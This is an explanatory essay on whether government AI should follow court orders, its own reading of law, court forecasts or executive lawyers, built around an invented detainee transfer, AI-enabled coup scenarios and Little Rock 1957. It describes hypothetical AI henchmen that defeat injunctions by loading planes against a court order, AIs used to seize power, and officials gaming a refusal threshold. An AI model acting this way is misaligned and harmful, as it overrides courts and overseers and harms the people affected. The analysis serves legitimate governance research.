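# Should Government AI Follow Court Orders or Its Own Reading of the Law?

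## Who decides what is lawful when an AI works for the state

State AI means AI systems that do the work of government, including military, police and administrative work. Some legal scholars want such systems to refuse illegal instructions, as the law already expects soldiers and civil servants to do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design standard under which an AI refuses illegal orders and also avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The standard leaves open what the AI should do when people disagree about what the law requires. The AI could defer to the courts or to the government's own lawyers, or rely on its own reading.

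An invented case shows how much these options differ. An immigration agency runs its detention centres through an AI that assigns guards, books transport and releases custody files. On a Friday evening, a senior official tells the AI to put forty detainees on a plane to a foreign prison at six the next morning. The agency's lawyers have advised in a memorandum that the transfer is legal. A lawyer for one of the detainees has written to the agency, citing a statute that she reads as entitling her client to a hearing first. No judge has reviewed the case.

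Under the court-order rule, the AI treats a valid court order as settling what is lawful in that dispute. No order exists on Friday night, so the designers have to supply a default. If the default is to carry on, the AI loads the plane and does what the agency's lawyers want until a judge acts. If it is to wait whenever someone raises a serious objection, any lawyer can delay a government operation by sending a plausible letter. The default matters most for acts that nobody can undo, which may include flying a person out of the country.

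Under the own-judgment rule, the AI reads the statute, the constitution and the precedents and acts on its own conclusion. If it agrees with the detainee's lawyer, it refuses to load the plane despite the agency's memorandum, and it loads the plane only if it agrees with the memorandum.

Under the court-prediction rule, the AI acts on its forecast of what a court would decide. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, mention this as one way for an AI to judge whether an action is legal. The forecast can differ from the AI's own reading of the law, since the AI might find the detainee's argument sound but still expect judges to side with the government. Designers would have to choose which court to forecast, the first judge or the highest court, and how much legal risk to accept. *Law-Following AI* would permit some risk, so a 30 per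 cent chance that a court would block the flight would not necessarily stop it.

Under the executive-reading rule, the AI accepts the interpretation of the government's own lawyers, so the plane leaves. This rule has a basis in American practice, where the President can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. The President usually leaves this task to the Attorney General, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Vice President Vance made a broader claim in a February 2025 post: "Judges aren't allowed to control the executive's legitimate power" (quoted in Connecticut Public, 2025, *What happens if Trump starts ignoring court rulings?*). That claim does little to settle the case of the Saturday flight, because the two lawyers disagree about whether the transfer is a legitimate use of power.

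### How a dispute becomes a court order

Most of the writing on this question is American and uses the terms of United States federal procedure. Courts review the government's conduct only when someone with a grievance brings a case, usually by suing the agency or official responsible. A detainee may instead have to petition for habeas corpus, which asks a court to examine whether the detention is lawful. Once a case is before them, judges mostly act on requests from the parties, though they can also act on their own initiative.

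The detainee's lawyer wants an injunction, which is a court's command to a party to do or not do something. *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) distinguishes three kinds by the stage of the case. A temporary restraining order prevents imminent harm for a short time, a preliminary injunction keeps things as they are while the case runs, and a permanent injunction follows a decision on the merits. Before that decision, the judge may have made only a preliminary assessment of who is likely to win. An AI under the court-order rule would therefore treat a provisional view as decisive, perhaps for months. Injunctions matter more against the government than against private parties, because people who challenge a federal policy generally cannot get money damages afterwards.

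Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*, lets a judge issue a restraining order without notice to the other side if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before that side could be heard. This is the only kind of order that could arrive in time on a Friday night, and it lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension.

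An injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone acting in concert with them, provided they have actual notice of it. That list covers the agency's director and guards, but it is less clear that it covers the agency's AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI is not a person. For now, the order constrains the AI only if someone has built the AI to obey it. The notice requirement is also a practical problem, because an official who controls the AI's inputs could keep it from learning of the order. A workable court-order rule would probably need to give the AI access to court records that the agency cannot block.

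A court's order is its command, and its opinion gives the reasons. Rule 65 requires the order to state its terms specifically and to describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. Suppose the judge writes that the statute requires a hearing before any transfer abroad, but orders the agency only to keep this one client in the country. The opinion favours the other thirty-nine detainees, but the order doesn't cover them, so an AI that follows the court-order rule strictly could still put them on the plane. Under the own-judgment or court-prediction rule, the AI would have good reason to keep them off, since the opinion is strong evidence both of what the law means and of what the next judge will do. According to *Law-Following AI*, American legal culture also widely accepts that officials owe judicial interpretations special respect even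 where no judgment binds them.

Some court decisions against the government do not order anyone to do anything. A declaratory judgment declares a policy unlawful, and a vacatur holds it invalid. As the Congressional Research Service explains, these remedies act on the policy, while an injunction acts on the agency and is the only one of the three that exposes it to contempt. Designers would have to decide whether the court-order rule covers declarations and vacaturs. If the rule excluded them, the AI would ignore a judge's formal finding that the whole transfer programme is illegal.

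The losing side can appeal, asking a higher court to overturn the decision, and it can usually appeal an injunction at once. Filing an appeal does not by itself suspend the injunction. The government must obey it, even if it turns out to be wrong, until it is reversed or a court grants a stay, an order that pauses the injunction while the higher court considers the case. The Supreme Court has called prompt obedience to every court order and judgment a "basic proposition", in a passage quoted by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

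Courts enforce injunctions through contempt. Civil contempt aims to force compliance or to compensate people harmed by disobedience, and a judge can fine or jail an official until the official complies. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and normally requires a prosecution. The President can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt. A 2018 survey summarised by the Congressional Research Service found that judges sometimes hold federal agencies and officials in contempt but rarely fine or jail them, and that appeals courts often halt the penalties. The marshals who would make an arrest belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the President. Noll (2025) argues in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* that courts still have tools that do not depend on the executive, including noncustodial sanctions and judicial deputies.

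Courts cannot jail an AI or deter it with a fine. But if AI does the booking, guarding and paperwork, and its designers have built it to obey injunctions, the agency cannot easily carry out a transfer that a court has forbidden, and it matters less who commands the marshals. This is the main practical advantage of the court-order rule.

| Rule | Before any ruling | A judge forbids the transfer | A higher court stays the judge's order |
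|---|---|---|---|
| Court-order | The designers' default decides | The AI stops | The default decides again |
| Own-judgment | The AI refuses if it finds the transfer illegal | The AI stops if it reads the law as requiring obedience to the order | The AI still refuses if it finds the transfer illegal |
| Court-prediction | The AI refuses if it expects a court to forbid the transfer | The AI stops, unless its design lets it act on an expected reversal | The AI revises its forecast and may go ahead |
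| Executive-reading | The AI goes ahead | The AI stops only if the agency's lawyers accept that the order applies | The AI goes ahead |

The own-judgment rule is closer to the court-order rule than its name suggests. The duty to obey an injunction is part of the law, so an AI that reads the law well will normally stop when a judge tells the agency to stop, even if it thinks the judge misread the statute. The two rules differ when the AI concludes that the court had no power to issue the order, and when a court allows something the AI considers illegal. In the second case, the AI can refuse without defying the court, because a judge who declines to block a transfer leaves the agency free to carry it out but does not order it to.

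The court-prediction rule has a weakness too, because it could lead an AI to disobey an order that is still in force. An AI that expects the Supreme Court to eventually side with the government might load the plane despite the first judge's order. A human official who did this would be in contempt. A sensible version of the rule would let the AI rely on forecasts only where no court order applies.

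### Why coups raise the question

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by one person or a small group who rely on AI systems instead of human cooperation. Until now, seizing or keeping power has required many soldiers to hold the streets, officials to process decrees, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats this reluctance as a crucial check on power throughout history. The paper says soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing these soldiers with AI that obeys one leader would remove the check. Even a partial replacement could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

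Replacing human officials with AI would remove more than the possibility of open refusal. Forethought's later essay *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that officials can also "slow-roll" an order they think unlawful, and that the friction of a large bureaucracy limits what a leader can impose. Commanders in South Korea refused orders during the crisis of December 2024. Human subordinates also have a selfish reason to hesitate, because they can go to prison for what they do on a superior's behalf. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan observe that an AI trained only for loyalty has no such fear, and might carry out an assassination order that they hope every human soldier would refuse.

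The obvious replacement for these lost refusals is to tell the AI to follow the law, but that still leaves the question of whose reading counts. Human soldiers face the same problem. Ghiotto (2025) argues that even if a president is personally immune from prosecution, a coup order is still unlawful, so the military should disobey it and serve as the final check. Ghiotto adds that this check assumes the orders are in fact unlawful. A manifestly unlawful order is one that an ordinary person can see is illegal without legal analysis, such as an order to shoot the leader of the opposition. When a leader works through emergency decrees and signed legal opinions, any illegality is much harder to see. Under the executive-reading rule, even a manifestly unlawful order would count as lawful once a compliant lawyer had approved it.

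Automation also makes a wrong answer more harmful. A thousand officers will interpret a doubtful order differently, and a plot can fail because some of them refuse. A thousand copies of one AI that follow the same rule are likely to reach the same conclusion at the same moment, so whether they all refuse an unlawful order or all carry it out depends on whether the rule has a gap.

Courts have a good claim to decide what is lawful. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan consider law that a democracy makes and its courts interpret a more legitimate and legible basis for constraining AI than moral principles that a company picks. An injunction is especially legible because it is short and specific, and outsiders can compare it with what the AI did. That comparison is far harder with an AI's private theory of the constitution. Courts also settle legal disagreements with decisions that people accept even if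 they think them wrong. Their rulings are also harder for an interested party to influence. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup. Such a leader can choose the government's lawyers and shape the information an AI uses to judge what is lawful or forecast how a court would rule. But an independent judge does not work for the leader, and judges normally hear the other side before issuing anything longer than a brief emergency order.

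The case against relying on courts is that each of these advantages holds only under certain conditions. Court capture, meaning political control of a court through appointments, removals, threats or changes to its powers, would let whoever controls the court direct any AI that follows its orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, judges under pressure from a head of state allow a president to replace officials with loyal AI. A leader who ignores judges may also have the AI altered so that it ignores them. Delay is a more ordinary failure. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical warden who forges a doctor's note to cut off medicine that a prisoner needs every day to keep his eyesight. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, when a restraining order would come too late to save his sight. Some disputes never reach a judge, because the operation is secret or because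 a detainee's family could not find a lawyer before six on Saturday morning.

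## Two 2025 proposals and their doubts about relying on courts

In 2025, two groups of researchers considered what a law-abiding government AI should do when the law is unclear. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar did so in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, and the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter did so in *Law-Following AI*. Both groups would give courts some influence over the AI, but neither would have it simply follow court orders, and both worry about giving judges too much control over it.

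### What the proposals ask for

Forethought wants AI developers to write a duty for AI to follow the law into their model specifications, which state how their models should behave, and into their terms of sale to governments. An AI with this duty would refuse to take part in a military coup or an illegal hacking operation. The duty has gaps, since some steps towards a coup may be legal. Secretly training an AI to be loyal to one executive might break no existing law, so the researchers want a separate ban on it.

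Forethought's plan for military AI aims to prevent any one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons to seize power. One way to do this is to keep human officers in the chain of command, each in charge of a few systems, so that a general has to work through them. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together only when several senior officials approve. Forethought suggests that a court might also be able to veto unlawful orders under this second arrangement. This is the closest the report comes to a court-order rule, and it does not explain how the veto would work.

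Unlike an injunction, such a veto would let a judge see the order before the AI carried it out, without anyone having to sue first. American judges already review search warrants in advance, but not military orders, so Congress would probably have to create the procedure. It would also have to decide whether the AI must wait for a judge's approval. Waiting would make the court part of the chain of command, and the military could lose a battle while the judge decided. But if the AI could go ahead unless a judge objected, a commander could act before the judge had finished reading the order.

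More tentatively, the researchers raise the idea that AI weapons should never fire on citizens at home and that only human soldiers should deal with a domestic uprising. This rule would need much less legal interpretation, because an AI could apply it without judging whether an emergency decree is valid. It would still have edge cases, such as foreign fighters mixed into a crowd of citizens.

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and his co-authors, starts from a different question about who should choose the limits on an AI's behaviour. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and it refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races. Many critics concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. The paper accepts that people of any politics have reason to worry when a small group of developers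 picks the values. But it argues that an AI shouldn't do whatever its user intends, because some users intend crimes. It offers the law as a constraint that is stricter than obedience to the user and more legitimate than a company's ethics. For the most sensitive government work, it proposes that an AI pass a test of how well it follows the law before it is deployed.

Part of the law's legitimacy comes from how a republic makes it. The American Constitution requires two chambers with different electorates to agree on a statute, and courts can strike the statute down if it violates basic rights. People also agree more about where to find the law than about where to find morality. The law has established procedures for settling disagreements about what it means, and ethics has nothing comparable. A company's own rules are weaker in these respects. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026)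 describes the choice of principles for a model specification as often opaque.

This argument depends on courts more than it may seem to. Clear legal texts support the own-judgment rule as much as any other, because an AI can read a statute without a judge's help. But human institutions run the procedures for deciding disputes, and an AI that acts on its own reading bypasses those procedures. A textbook by Dan Hendrycks, which *Law-Following AI* quotes in a footnote, makes the law's legitimacy depend on an interpreter who is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique". An AI company's training staff would shape how the AI reads the law, but voters don't appoint them and can't easily criticise them. The own-judgment rule could therefore let the developer's values back into the AI's decisions through legal interpretation.

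### Three ways to read an unclear law

Even the most carefully written law will leave some cases unclear. Forethought considers three ways an AI could handle them and finds a danger in each.

The AI could try to infer what a text's author intended. For the Saturday flight, it would ask what the legislators who passed the hearing statute wanted to happen to people like the detainee. The researchers object that this gives authors too much power, because an author may have had intentions that no other reader could find in the text. A very capable AI might detect those intentions and act on them. The danger seems greater for a model specification than for a statute, because a few employees could write a specification with a hidden purpose, while several hundred legislators are unlikely to share one.

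The AI could instead predict how an official committee would interpret the text. Courts already do this job for the law, so in legal cases this is the court-prediction rule. Forethought objects that if superhuman AI systems were widely deployed and deferred fully to a committee, the committee could stage a coup.

Human officials have never deferred to courts that completely. The researchers imagine a supreme court that claims legislative and executive power without any legal basis, and they expect the military would be unlikely to support it. The legislative part of the example is realistic, since Venezuela's supreme court took over the legislature's powers in 2017. If the researchers are right about the military, a court's power depends partly on whether soldiers and officials find its rulings reasonable enough to carry out. An AI that always deferred to courts would remove this check on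 judges, just as an AI that always obeyed the president would remove the check on presidents.

The warning has less force against a narrow court-order rule, because a judge who can only stop things cannot easily run a country. An order forbidding a flight just keeps a plane on the ground, while an order to arrest legislators works only if the AI carries it out. Designers could make the AI obey orders to stop but examine orders to act more closely. The drawback is that courts sometimes need to make a government act, for example to bring back a person it deported illegally. A court could also still help a coup through prohibitions alone, such as by forbidding officials to certify an election.

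Forethought finds a variation on court prediction more promising. The AI would predict how the same judges would rule if they were sane and acted in good faith. It would then not follow a ruling in which a court grabbed power for itself, because honest judges would not make such a ruling. The researchers admit that this standard is less well defined. It also gives the final say to the AI instead of the judges. When a real court issues a surprising ruling, the AI has to decide whether the judges are acting in bad faith or have reached a conclusion it did not expect, so in a crisis the good-faith version would work much like the own-judgment rule.

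The remaining option is to let the AI judge for itself which readings of the text are reasonable. The researchers worry that someone who wants to seize power could search the statutes for a technical loophole nobody anticipated, and that an AI that reads texts closely might agree the loophole exists. Developers could train the AI to treat such loopholes as unreasonable, but the researchers expect the judgment calls to become difficult quickly.

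*Law-Following AI* adds a danger that can arise without a bad actor. An AI reasoning from the legal materials might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, which could threaten the stability of the legal order. Suppose the AI that runs the detention centres decides that the constitution has always required a jury trial before immigration detention. A law professor who believed this would write an article, but the AI could open every centre in the country on the same morning. The paper also points out that the law may have no right answer in some disputes. Even where it has one, outsiders need some way to tell a good-faith interpretation from a rationalisation.

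An AI that relies on its own reading of the law also needs a theory of interpretation, which somebody has to choose. In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI, and their proceedings include the question of whether such an AI should be a textualist, who goes by the words of a statute, or a purposivist, who goes by what the statute was meant to achieve. O'Keefe and colleagues note that designers have to make choices like this explicitly and be comfortable with an AI carrying them out automatically and at scale. A single model used across the government would apply one answer everywhere, whereas human judges differ on the question, sit on different courts and can overrule one another.

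Despite these dangers, neither team rules out letting AI use its own judgment. To reduce the risk of coups, Forethought wants military AIs to "make their own judgments and sometimes refuse orders" even when a military leader insists the orders are legal. That is hard to reconcile with the executive-reading rule. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes further in a passage that *Law-Following AI* quotes. In an ambiguous constitutional crisis, military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law, or it could stay out and leave the crisis to the human military. Staying out works only while a human military still exists. Even then it may favour one side, because an AI that normally guards the legislature helps the attackers by doing nothing.

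Forethought's firmest advice is that developers should spend a very large amount of effort and computing power on finding edge cases, including absurd and controversial ones, and then look for principles that fail catastrophically as rarely as possible. This is a way to compare rules, but it doesn't settle which one to choose. People would also have to decide which results count as failures, and in a constitutional crisis they may disagree about that too. In 2026, Forethought still wanted more people to work on the question of how an AI should decide whether an action is likely to break the law.

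An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, applies the committee idea to companies' own rules. It proposes that each AI company have an internal court to interpret its AI constitution, and that the company use the rulings to modify its model. By default the members would be full-time employees, though outsiders, government officials or people elected by users might serve later. Such a court could make a specification more consistent, but it would be a poor judge of what the government may lawfully do because its members would work for a government supplier.

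### Predicting what a court would decide

O'Keefe and his co-authors find court prediction more appealing at first sight than leaving the AI to its own reasoning. It ties the AI's decisions to courts, a human authority that already resolves disputes when the law is controversial or has no clear answer. It also has a long history in legal thought. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make people suffer if they do or fail to do certain things. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that this view has been substantially criticized as a theory of what law is. But someone who rejects the theory can still use predictions to decide what to do when the law is uncertain.

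The rule takes a side in a constitutional dispute. Most American lawyers accept the Supreme Court's statement in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that it is judges' job "to say what the law is". A minority, the departmentalists, deny that courts have the final say over the other branches on what the law means. They would think an AI that relies on predictions of how judges will rule gives the courts too much authority.

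Many of the legal rules that bind a government never come before a judge. *Law-Following AI* quotes the legal scholar Trevor Morrison, who calls such questions "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", meaning one a court can decide. For instance, American courts have usually declined to rule on whether a President needed Congress's approval for a military strike. If the AI predicts what courts will actually do, it will put the chance of a court forbidding the strike near zero and go ahead. If it predicts what a court would say if forced to answer, it has few rulings to learn from and must rely mostly on its own reading of the law. For secret and military operations, where a coup is most likely to begin, a rule based on predicting courts therefore either permits almost everything or amounts to the own-judgment rule.

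An AI might also be able to change the outcome it is trying to predict. It could expect to win a case because someone will bribe a judge, hide evidence, lie under oath or obtain a presidential pardon. The scholars say none of this affects whether the conduct is legal, so the AI must leave it out of the prediction.

They find a model for this restriction in American federal courts. When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court, the judge often has to apply state law. If the state's courts have not settled the point, the judge makes an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case, about how the state's highest court would rule. The judge may study that court's past decisions and reasoning, but it would be improper to base the guess on the deciding justice being easy to bribe.

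For state AI, the restriction should probably cover more than crimes. The AI that runs the Saturday flight might predict that the detainee will not find a lawyer in time, or that a judge will drop the case once the plane has landed. Both predictions could be accurate without making the transfer legal. A sound forecast has to be about what an honest court would decide if it heard the full case before the flight. Federal judges also stop making Erie guesses once the state's highest court rules, and follow that ruling instead. This supports letting state AI rely on forecasts only where no court order applies.

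Forecasts also depend on court records, which are imperfect evidence of how judges think. O'Keefe and colleagues report that judicial opinions often intentionally omit some of the reasoning behind them, and that briefs from even the largest law firms frequently contain errors. A forecast is also less useful than a ruling to the people it affects. A detainee who learns only that the AI gave her a 12 per cent chance of winning has no reasoning to dispute. The workshop discussed systems that map a legal argument step by step, so that a person can see which step to challenge, but an argument written after the forecast may not show how the AI reached it.

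Court prediction could also slow changes in the law. Courts often reconsider a rule because an official or a citizen has broken it and ended up in court. If every government AI avoids whatever it expects a court to reject, fewer of these cases will arise. *Law-Following AI* makes the more general point that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. The Cambridge workshop compared automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for traffic laws they support. These are reasons to let the AI take some legal risks in minor matters, but they are much weaker when the disputed act is a deportation or an air strike.

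### One judge and thousands of agents

An injunction normally binds the parties to one case. An AI that updates its understanding of the law after each decision could spread a ruling much further. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a system in which a single district judge, who sits at the lowest level of the federal courts, could change the law for every law-following AI. Even if all judges were honest, such a system would magnify the effect of one judge's unusual philosophy or mistake. It would also give everyone with a stake in the government's AI a reason to pressure that judge.

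*Law-Following AI* suggests, as one possible safeguard, that disputes about the law governing these systems should start before a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases, on the ground that such cases need unusually wide public acceptance. Random selection would stop a litigant from picking a friendly judge, and a panel would limit the influence of any one judge's views. But assembling a panel takes longer than finding one judge, and the forty detainees have only until six in the morning, so a single judge might still need the power to pause the flight until the panel meets.

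A President can issue readings of the law that bind the executive branch, so a statute that makes government AI refuse some of them might intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law. The scholars list this as an open question. The answer may depend on which rule the statute imposes. Under the own-judgment or court-prediction rule, the AI could overrule the President's lawyers before any judge had considered the dispute. Under the court-order rule, the AI would depart from their reading only after a court had ruled against the government, when the President's claim to the last word is much weaker. This gives Congress a reason to prefer the court-order rule even if another rule would produce better legal answers.

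### When a loyal AI defeats a court order

Making the AI loyal to officials and letting courts control the officials may not be enough. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever this serves the person it works for. A henchman may look law-abiding for long periods, but only to keep its boss out of trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

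Suppose a judge orders the agency's director to cancel the Saturday flight, and the director tells the AI to cancel it. An AI that follows instructions literally will keep the plane on the ground. But developers have good reasons to build AI that acts on what a person wants rather than on the literal words. Such an AI may conclude that the director gave the instruction only because of the court order and still wants the flight to leave, and it may then load the plane.

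Contempt of court might not help. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Bryan* (1950) that a person charged with contempt for failing to comply with an order ordinarily has a complete defence if they prove they were unable to comply. The director can show the judge the instruction and say that the AI ignored it. A capable AI can predict that, because of this defence, the director will face little punishment for its disobedience. *Law-Following AI* similarly concludes in a footnote that an agent will disobey an injunction whenever it can benefit its principal without exposing them to contempt, unless designers build it to follow injunctions.

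Judges could narrow the defence. They have become stricter with people who move money into trusts whose terms require the trustee to ignore instructions given under court order. Treating officials the same way would give the director a reason to want the AI to comply. It could also be unfair, because a director whose AI had obeyed every earlier instruction might be honestly surprised when it disobeyed this one. Courts may not change the rule until they have seen several such cases, which would be too late to stop the planes in those cases from leaving.

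Designers cannot solve the problem by telling the AI to obey every instruction that someone gives under pressure. If a kidnapper forces the director to order a prisoner's release, the AI should hesitate. It must distinguish a judge's lawful compulsion from a criminal's threat, which means treating the court order as binding in its own right. This is a strong argument for obedience to court orders as a minimum, even for designers who prefer another rule for disputes that no court has decided.

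### The forty detainees in numbers

An invented example shows how each rule would work while a case is pending. Suppose the agency wants to transfer 40 people a day and the first ruling comes after ten days, so it could transfer 400 people before a judge decides. All of them have the same legal claim to a hearing. The AI forecasts a 30 per cent chance that a court would forbid the transfers, and its designers have told it to refuse when that chance is above 20 per cent.

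Here, a transfer counts as wrongful if the court later holds that the person had a right to stay for a hearing, and a refusal counts as wrongful if the court holds that the agency was free to transfer the person. If the AI flies all 400 people out, the expected number of wrongful transfers is 120 (30 per cent), compared with 280 wrongful refusals (70 per cent) if it keeps them all. These are averages, and the actual number will be either zero or 400 because one legal question decides every case.

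The court-prediction AI refuses, because 30 is more than 20. The other rules don't use the forecast, so under them the AI acts as it would have on the Friday night.

Choosing a refusal threshold means judging how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let *p* be the chance that a court would forbid the transfer, and suppose a wrongful transfer is *k* times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The expected harm is *pk* from going ahead and 1 − *p* from refusing, so refusing is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). A threshold of 20 per cent therefore treats a wrongful transfer as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Four times may be too low in this case, because a person whom the AI wrongly keeps back loses about ten days, while a person in a foreign prison may never return.

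Other government work needs a different threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target could endanger the human allies who rely on it. That refusal may be as irreversible as a wrongful attack.

Officials can also get below a fixed threshold by withholding information. If the agency keeps the lawyer's letter from the AI and the forecast falls from 30 to 15 per cent, all 400 people are transferred. The official only has to make the objection look a little weaker, without convincing the AI that the transfers are legal.

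A single dispute can end in only one of two results under each rule, so comparing the rules takes more cases. Suppose there are ten disputes like this one, each with 400 people waiting. The AI forecasts a 10 per cent chance that a court would forbid the transfers in five of them, and a 70 per cent chance in the other five. If courts forbid transfers at about the rates the AI forecasts, they would on average forbid 1,600 of the 4,000 transfers and allow 2,400. Suppose also that the own-judgment AI agrees with the courts 70 per cent of the time, whichever way they rule, and that the agency's lawyers approve everything. The last column counts each wrongful transfer as four wrongful refusals, to match the 20 per cent threshold.

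| Rule | Wrongful transfers | Wrongful refusals | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-order, carrying on by default | 1,600 | 0 | 6,400 |
| Court-order, waiting by default | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Court-prediction | 200 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Own-judgment | 480 | 720 | 2,640 |
| Executive-reading | 1,600 | 0 | 6,400 |

The AI that predicts court rulings does best here because it separates weak objections from strong ones. It lets the flights go in the five disputes the detainees will probably lose and stops them in the five they will probably win. It would lose this advantage if its forecasts were no better than chance. The AI that uses its own judgment does slightly worse than one that simply waits, but it would do better than the waiting AI if it agreed with the courts more often.

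The scoring favours court prediction, however, because it treats whatever the courts decide as correct. If a president filled the courts with loyalists who approved every transfer, the court-prediction AI would learn to expect approval and fly all 4,000 people out, and the scoring would count no mistakes. An own-judgment AI that refused to load the planes would score badly even though it was right. The scores are a fair guide to ordinary disputes before independent courts, but almost no guide to cases where the courts have been captured.

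Until a judge rules, a court-order rule that lets the AI carry on by default scores the same as the executive-reading rule. Suppose a court forbids the whole transfer programme on the tenth day and the appeal takes another fifty. If the agency's lawyers insist the order does not apply, an AI that accepts their reading could transfer 2,000 more people during the appeal, while an AI under the court-order rule would transfer none.

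The speed of the courts matters as much as the choice of rule. If the first ruling came after two days instead of ten, every number in the table would fall by four fifths. The court-order rule with a default of carrying on would then have a weighted total of 1,280, which is better than the total for court prediction with a ten-day wait. In a 2026 essay, Forethought says judicial review may one day have to run at machine speed, but admits it has no great answers about how to do that while keeping democratic values. If a case never reaches a court, an AI that carries on by default will transfer 14,600 people a year.

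## Little Rock, 1957–58: why officials must obey orders they think wrong

Faster rulings would protect the forty detainees only if the government obeyed the courts. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a school that was about to admit them under a plan a federal judge had approved. American lawyers still cite that dispute when they argue about whether an official must obey a court he thinks is wrong.

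### Soldiers at Central High School

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that states may not segregate public schools by race. Three days later the Little Rock school board resolved to comply, as the Court recounted in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958). The board planned to desegregate the high schools first, in autumn 1957, and every grade by 1963. Black plaintiffs sued for faster change, but the district judge upheld the plan and an appeals court agreed.

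State politicians worked against desegregation. In November 1956 Arkansas amended its constitution to make the legislature oppose the desegregation rulings "in every Constitutional manner". On 2 September 1957, the day before the nine students were due at Central High School, Governor Orval Faubus sent the Arkansas National Guard there and declared the school off limits to Black students. Nobody in Little Rock had asked him to, and the mayor thought the city police could cope. The school board went back to the district judge, who told it to go ahead with desegregation. On 4 September guardsmen turned the students away, and they kept them out for most of the next three weeks.

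The Guard was not disobeying any order addressed to it. The judge had commanded the school board and the superintendent, and the governor was not a party to the case. Federal lawyers had to investigate, enter the case and ask for an injunction against the governor, which the judge granted on 20 September. The Guard then left. The students got in with a police escort on Monday 23 September, but the police could not control the crowd and took them out that morning. Two days later President Eisenhower sent federal troops, and soldiers stayed for the rest of the school year. According to EBSCO's case summary, *Cooper v. Aaron*, Eisenhower personally disagreed with *Brown* but had made it clear that he would enforce the courts' decrees.

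If an AI had been running the Guard under the court-order rule, with a default of carrying on, it would have done what the human guardsmen did, blocking the door until 20 September and then leaving. Under the court-prediction rule, it would probably never have gone to the school, because after *Brown* nobody could seriously expect a federal court to approve of the blockade. Under the executive-reading rule, it might have stayed even after the injunction if the governor's lawyers had told it that the judge had no power over him. Under the own-judgment rule, the result would have depended on how the AI read the Fourteenth Amendment, which many Southern lawyers in 1957 read differently from the justices.

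The injunction also did nothing about the crowd. It removed the state's soldiers from the school entrance, but the students could not enter safely until the President, whom no court had ordered to act, decided to intervene. Similarly, an AI that obeys only orders addressed to it can stop obstructing a court without helping it.

In February 1958 the school board asked the district court to let it send the students back to segregated schools and postpone the desegregation plan, eventually proposing a delay of two and a half years. It described a year of turmoil, which it blamed largely on the governor and the legislature. The district judge agreed in June, the appeals court reversed him in August, and the Supreme Court met in a special term to hear the case before school opened. The Court ruled against the delay on 12 September, the day after the final argument, and published its reasons on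 29 September. For the seventeen days in between, the board had to obey an order that came with almost no explanation.

The justices held that the state could not use disorder its own officials had caused as an excuse for delay. They wrote that this was "enough to dispose of the case", but they also wanted to answer Faubus and the legislature. According to a teaching edition in the Open Casebook, those officials claimed that *Brown* did not bind them because they had not been parties to it. The justices replied that the Constitution is the supreme law and that, under *Marbury*, judges interpret it. They concluded that their interpretation in *Brown* was itself supreme law, binding every state official who swears to support the Constitution.

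The justices had already decided the case, so the casebook's editor calls this passage dicta, meaning remarks a court did not need to make. According to Young (2015), in *Constitutionalism Outside the Courts*, nobody today doubts the result, but scholars and judges have had much more trouble with the broader statement. The justices seem to have struggled with it too. *The Irrepressible Myth of Cooper v. Aaron* (2019) traces the opinion through six drafts and describes a great internal debate about whether the Court could bind everyone who takes the oath. The justices softened their claim that the point was already settled, but they still called it "settled doctrine" in the published version.

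The judgment did not end resistance in Little Rock. Faubus closed the city's public high schools to Black and white students alike for the 1958–59 school year. An AI that obeyed only the exact terms of the injunction against him could have helped him close them.

### Why obey a decision you think is wrong

Faubus thought the justices had misread the Constitution. If officials had to obey only correct rulings, each official would decide which rulings were correct, and Faubus could have kept his soldiers where they were. The legal scholars Alexander and Schauer (1997) gave a reason to obey even when the court is wrong, in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation*.

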